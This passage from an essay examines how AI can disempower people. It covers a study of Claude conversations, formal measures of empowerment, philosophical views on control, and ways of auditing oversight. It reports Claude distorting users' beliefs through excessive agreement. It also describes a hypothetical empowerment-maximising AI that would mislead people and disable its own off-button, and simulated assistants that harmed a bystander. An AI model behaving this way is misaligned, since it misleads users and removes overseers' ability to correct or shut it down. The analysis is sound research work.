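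Drift in one's own beliefs or choices is harder to notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to write her public comment, then send it without noticing that it supports the developers.

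One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. The researchers usually couldn't see what a person did after a conversation, so they mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether the conversation could have distorted the person's beliefs, judgments or actions.

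Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the person already thought. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Signs of actual distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample), and of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

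Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. This suggests that ratings can reflect a loss only after people recognise it. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore make unnoticed losses more common.

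The study is limited to Claude and to single conversations, so the researchers couldn't follow people over time. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose during 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the result, though they published findings unfavorable to its product.

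Their definition also leaves out much of what political theorists mean by power. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her values counts as situationally empowered. So does Ana, as long as she knows the panel is gone and still acts as she thinks right. The low rates are therefore not evidence of how many people have lost a say in shared decisions.

People may also recognise a gain correctly and only later see the harm that follows. Galiè and Farnworth interviewed dairy farmers in Tanzania, where a development project had helped women to sell more milk. Five women described their higher incomes as a step towards empowerment, because they relied less on their husbands. Their husbands then contributed less to the household, and three of the husbands left. The women had to feed their families mostly or entirely by themselves, and said they felt less empowered than before they had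 the extra money. If surveyed just after their incomes rose, they would have reported a gain.

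## Whether gains in ability can make up for lost control

Anyone who says that Ana's free month makes up for her lost vote is claiming both that gains and losses can be measured on a single scale and that the loss was acceptable if the total went up. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, because a person can be better off on balance and still have a complaint.

### Comparing everything a person could bring about

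We can compare two positions without a scale by listing every future that a person could bring about from each. Oberman ranks one position above another only if its list contains everything on the other list. In other words, the higher position must be at least as good whatever the person wants. This leaves many pairs of positions unranked. For example, a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel can each bring about futures that the other can't.

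Suppose the town is considering a road past Ana's bakery. Before AI, she could keep her shop, and her vote decided whether to build the road if the other two panellists disagreed. Now she can also open a second shop, export biscuits, or do both, but the software has decided that the town will build the road.

| Future | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| One shop, no road | Yes | No |
| One shop, road | Yes | Yes |
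| Two shops, road | No | Yes |
| One shop that exports, road | No | Yes |
| Two shops that export, road | No | Yes |

Neither list contains the other, so which position is better for Ana depends on what she wants. Her old one was better for keeping lorries off her street, and her new one is better for selling biscuits abroad. More business ability wouldn't change this. Even if AI let her run fifty shops, she would still lack the option she once had of keeping the lorries out.

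So the comparison shows that Ana lost something, but to judge how much it matters, we need to weight the items on the lists. Oberman points out that all sensible ways of turning such lists into numbers agree when one list contains the other, and disagree only when neither does. Neither of Ana's lists contains the other, so the choice of measure may determine whether we conclude that AI empowered or disempowered her.

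### Counting the results a person can tell apart

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called "empowerment". It is the largest amount of information that can pass from an agent's actions to what the agent later perceives. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity and use it to measure phone lines. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, because they could use it later. The measure doesn't fall when people leave an ability unused, so it avoids Morriss's exercise fallacy. It is zero when nothing a person does makes a difference she can perceive.

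If each action always has the same result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the person can tell apart. By this measure, Ana's empowerment has risen from 1 bit to 2 bits, because she had two possible futures before and has four now.

Influence scores lower on this measure when its effect is uncertain. If Ana's two colleagues again vote as if by coin toss, proposals pass 75% of the time when she supports them and 25% of the time when she opposes them. Her vote scores only 0.19 bits, although it decides half of all proposals. Her choice between white and brown paper bags scores a full bit, because she always gets the bags she picks.

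*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A person has four possible goals and three turns. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives her seven switches, and on each turn she can flip one or leave them alone. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. Another assistant lets her reach any one goal on any turn, or none at all, which makes 13 possible results, or 3.7 bits. An AI system designed to maximise her empowerment, measured in bits, would give her the switches. Similarly, the delivery app could offer Ana dozens of ways to arrange her screen but no way to question her place in the listings.

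### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that avoids this problem by starting from goals. For each goal on a list, *C* is the chance that a person would reach it if she pursued it, reduced if reaching it takes a long time. The chance comes from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. The person's power in bits is:

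I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. With ζ = 2, two goals she is certain to reach give her 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give her log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

When two parts of a person's life don't affect each other, their bits add up. Before AI, Ana had 1 bit from the road and 0 bits from her business, where only one outcome was possible. Now she has 0 bits from the road, and her business score depends on her chances. The table assumes that she can certainly keep one shop.

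| | Business | Road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Now, with chances of 80% for a second shop, 60% for exporting and 50% for both | 1.17 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Now, with chances of 70%, 50% and 40% | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |

A modest change in Ana's business prospects reverses the verdict. One more planning decision of the same kind would also reverse it, because she would have had one more bit beforehand. The formula treats all goals on the list alike, so whoever writes the list largely decides how much the road matters.

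To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use a second formula:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

The larger ξ (xi) is, the more weight the formula gives to whoever has least. Suppose ξ is 3 and eight residents have 1 bit each. The sum inside the brackets is 8 × ⅛ = 1. If one resident drops to 0 bits, that resident's term alone is 1, so no gain by the other seven can bring the sum back down to 1.

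This protection applies only between people. Within one person's score, gains can offset losses. An AI system that followed the formula could not enlarge Ana's business by taking away a neighbour's last bit of power, but it could take away Ana's own vote if she got a second shop in return.

Heitzig and Potham worked out how such a system would probably behave in simple imagined situations. It would offer people a limited number of options, because people choose badly from long lists. If people gave it a mistaken order 10% of the time, it would ask them to confirm once before acting. It would usually divide resources equally, and it would make binding promises so that people could plan. But it might also mislead people about how others were likely to behave, if the false beliefs helped them reach more goals.

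A system whose only purpose was to empower people would usually let them pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would end its help permanently. It might therefore take away one of their means of controlling it. Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise people's total power. That reasoning holds only if the total includes everything that matters about control.

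### What these measures miss about power-over

Channel capacity and Heitzig and Potham's individual score each describe what one person can do. If an assistant raises that person's score by getting in someone else's way, the score leaves out the other person's loss. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a small grid where an assistant helped a user while a bystander did other errands. Depending on its aim and abilities, the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 96% of layouts.

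Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box on the grid and freeze the bystander. When it aimed to help with the user's likely goal, the bystander lost influence in 96% of layouts, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the way. That fell to 27% when the assistant aimed to maximise the user's influence. In one layout, a different assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

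Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to raise the influence of both people. In layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this improved the bystander's position about half the time and made no clear difference otherwise, but the user reached fewer goals. Unlike real people, the simulated people didn't adapt to the assistant.

Scoring everybody would reveal the bystander's loss, but it wouldn't show who has power over whom. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not study people's influence over each other's power. Their formula also uses the chances people have if the AI system behaves as expected. The subjects of Pettit's oil-rich ruler would therefore score well as long as everyone expected him to stay generous.

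Oberman's guarantee assumes that the other party does its worst, so the ruler's subjects would score badly. He separately credits the help that a kind adviser actually gives. It seems sensible to keep two numbers for Ana as well, one for how well she is doing with her AI provider's cooperation and one for how much of that she could count on without it.

### If only the results matter

Suppose everyone agrees on the weights and Ana's total has gone up. Suppose also that the planning software decides well by the residents' own standards, with safer streets and lower rents than under the panel. Some philosophers would say that Ana then has nothing to complain about.

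Brennan (2016), a philosopher describing his book *Against Democracy*, says a single vote protects a person about as well as a bucket protects against a flood. He thinks a society should use whatever political system produces the most just results. For example, it might limit voting to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. If 95% passed, he doubts that they would dominate the other 5%, as long as courts of appeal and similar checks remained.

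Brennan's point about single votes applies better to large elections than to Ana's panel, where her vote decided half of all proposals. If 10,000 other people each voted as if by coin toss, her vote would decide the result about 0.8% of the time. But Brennan also says that "how we vote matters", even though no individual vote does. Software that replaces an electorate removes every vote, so he can't conclude that the town has lost nothing just because one vote rarely decides an election. He would have to show that the software does better than all the voters together.

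In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that the right political system is whichever feasible one would have the best consequences. A system with miserable results could be the right choice if every alternative were slightly worse. He also points out that voting doesn't guarantee equality. In an example based on Northern Ireland, a permanent Protestant majority votes to subordinate Catholics, who still have all their political rights.

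By Arneson's standard, the town should keep the software if it will continue to make better decisions than any alternative. This is hard to check, because good decisions in the software's first year are only weak evidence of how well it will decide in its twentieth.

### Complaints that benefits don't answer

Other philosophers think that losing control can wrong people even when the results are good. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) applies his point about the oil-rich ruler to an employer. If a boss could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets her speak freely at election time, she has latitude but not liberty. Higher pay wouldn't change that, because she would still need her boss's permission to speak. Ana would be in a similar position if a company could rewrite the town's planning software whenever it liked, even if the software's rules were good.

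But in Pettit's account, domination requires an agent that can interfere and knows that it can. If nobody could change the software and it wasn't itself an agent, Ana would be subject to it roughly as she is subject to the weather. A future AI system that counted as an agent could dominate the town no matter how good its decisions were.

Pettit thinks people need only enough security from other people's power to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs or choosing where to live. A bank's power over Ana's business may therefore be a more serious matter than the road.

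The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who proposed the amendment to Abizadeh's formula, objects for a different reason. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have a claim not to stand below anyone else, and that appeals to freedom or a fair distribution of goods can't fully explain this claim. If the mayor's friends could get planning rules changed and Ana could not, a second shop wouldn't make her their equal.

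Kolodny's objection is weaker against a machine, because he thinks people can be inferior only to other people. As Arneson notes, Kolodny's ideal requires people to have equal influence, but it doesn't require them to have any. If a random process that nobody controlled made every decision, everyone would have no influence and nobody would stand below anyone else. The same would be true of software that nobody controlled. Such software might even be better than the panel, whose three members had influence that other residents lacked.

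In *Replies*, Kolodny considers people who are inferior to others because of impersonal arrangements. One remedy is to give everyone equal influence over the arrangements. Another is to change the arrangements so that nobody has more power, authority or undeserved regard than anyone else. Good planning software could conceivably make that change without giving everyone equal influence.

The table applies these views to three versions of software that decides well.

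| View | A company can change it at will | Nobody can change it | Residents can replace it by an equal vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only results matter (Brennan, Arneson) | Acceptable if the company uses its power well | Acceptable if it keeps deciding well | Acceptable if residents vote well |
| No domination (Pettit) | Objectionable if it affects basic liberties | Acceptable unless the software is an agent | Mostly acceptable, if minorities are secure |
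| No inferiority (Kolodny) | Objectionable, because some people stand above others | Acceptable | Acceptable |

### Control as protection for the gains

Even people who care only about results have a reason to want control, because they may need it to keep the results good. Suppose the software is worth 10 a year more to the town than the panel was, in whatever unit the residents use. Each year there is a 2% chance that it goes wrong, and a faulty version is worth 40 a year less than the panel. If the town can always fix it after one bad year, the expected gain over 20 years is:

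20 × (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40) = 180

If the town can't fix the software, any fault lasts, and the expected gain over 20 years is about 14. After 22 years, it is slightly below zero. The software is equally good at the start in both cases, so a comparison after one year would show no difference. If the yearly chance of a fault were one in 10,000, the power to fix the software would be worth very little over 20 years.

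Brennan and Arneson could both accept this argument, since it requires that somebody be able to notice a fault and act on it, but not that Ana vote on every road. A handover is therefore less serious if people can undo it. The argument also counts against Heitzig and Potham's system disabling the button that destroys it. People could still pause the system, but only if the fault hadn't also affected the pause button.

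### Measuring disempowerment without counting all AI use as loss

Counting how much work AI does is the simplest way to track disempowerment, but it doesn't distinguish help from lost control. AI does nearly all of Ana's paperwork, and she is glad to be rid of it. Engineers may still decide what their program does even when AI writes all the code.

Sharma and colleagues avoid this mistake in how they define disempowerment in their study of conversations with Claude. They don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment in itself, since someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see her situation accurately and act on her values. Deferring to someone or changing one's behaviour counts only if it distorts a person's beliefs, judgments or actions. Small instances can also add up, because a person who acts on a false belief may end up in circumstances she would not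 have chosen.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that an AI provider could calculate from its records. It compares how often people get what they were trying to get with how often they would have got it by chance. Suppose there are ten possible goals and people reach the one they want in 80% of sessions. If a typical session satisfies only two of the ten goals, the chance rate is 20%. With *p* for the success rate and *q* for the chance rate, the measure is:

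p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits

If a typical session satisfies eight of the ten goals no matter what people want, the chance rate is also 80% and the measure is zero. People are equally satisfied in both cases, but only the first gives evidence that their goals affect the results. Heavy use of AI doesn't lower the score.

The measure has to be read alongside the success rate, because a system that reliably gave people something other than what they wanted would also score above zero. It requires knowing what each person was trying to do, and the result depends on which goals are listed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the measure for monitoring a system, not training one.

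A council could adapt the idea to shared decisions. If the council granted 80% of residents' planning requests, but its software would have granted the same 80% without seeing them, the score would be zero.

The council could also deliberately put a mistake into one of the software's proposals and see whether anybody notices and can stop it. A planner who approves everything would fail, while one who uses the software heavily but checks its work could pass. The test would probably miss some failures, such as when a planner spots a real mistake but says nothing for fear of being blamed for the delay.
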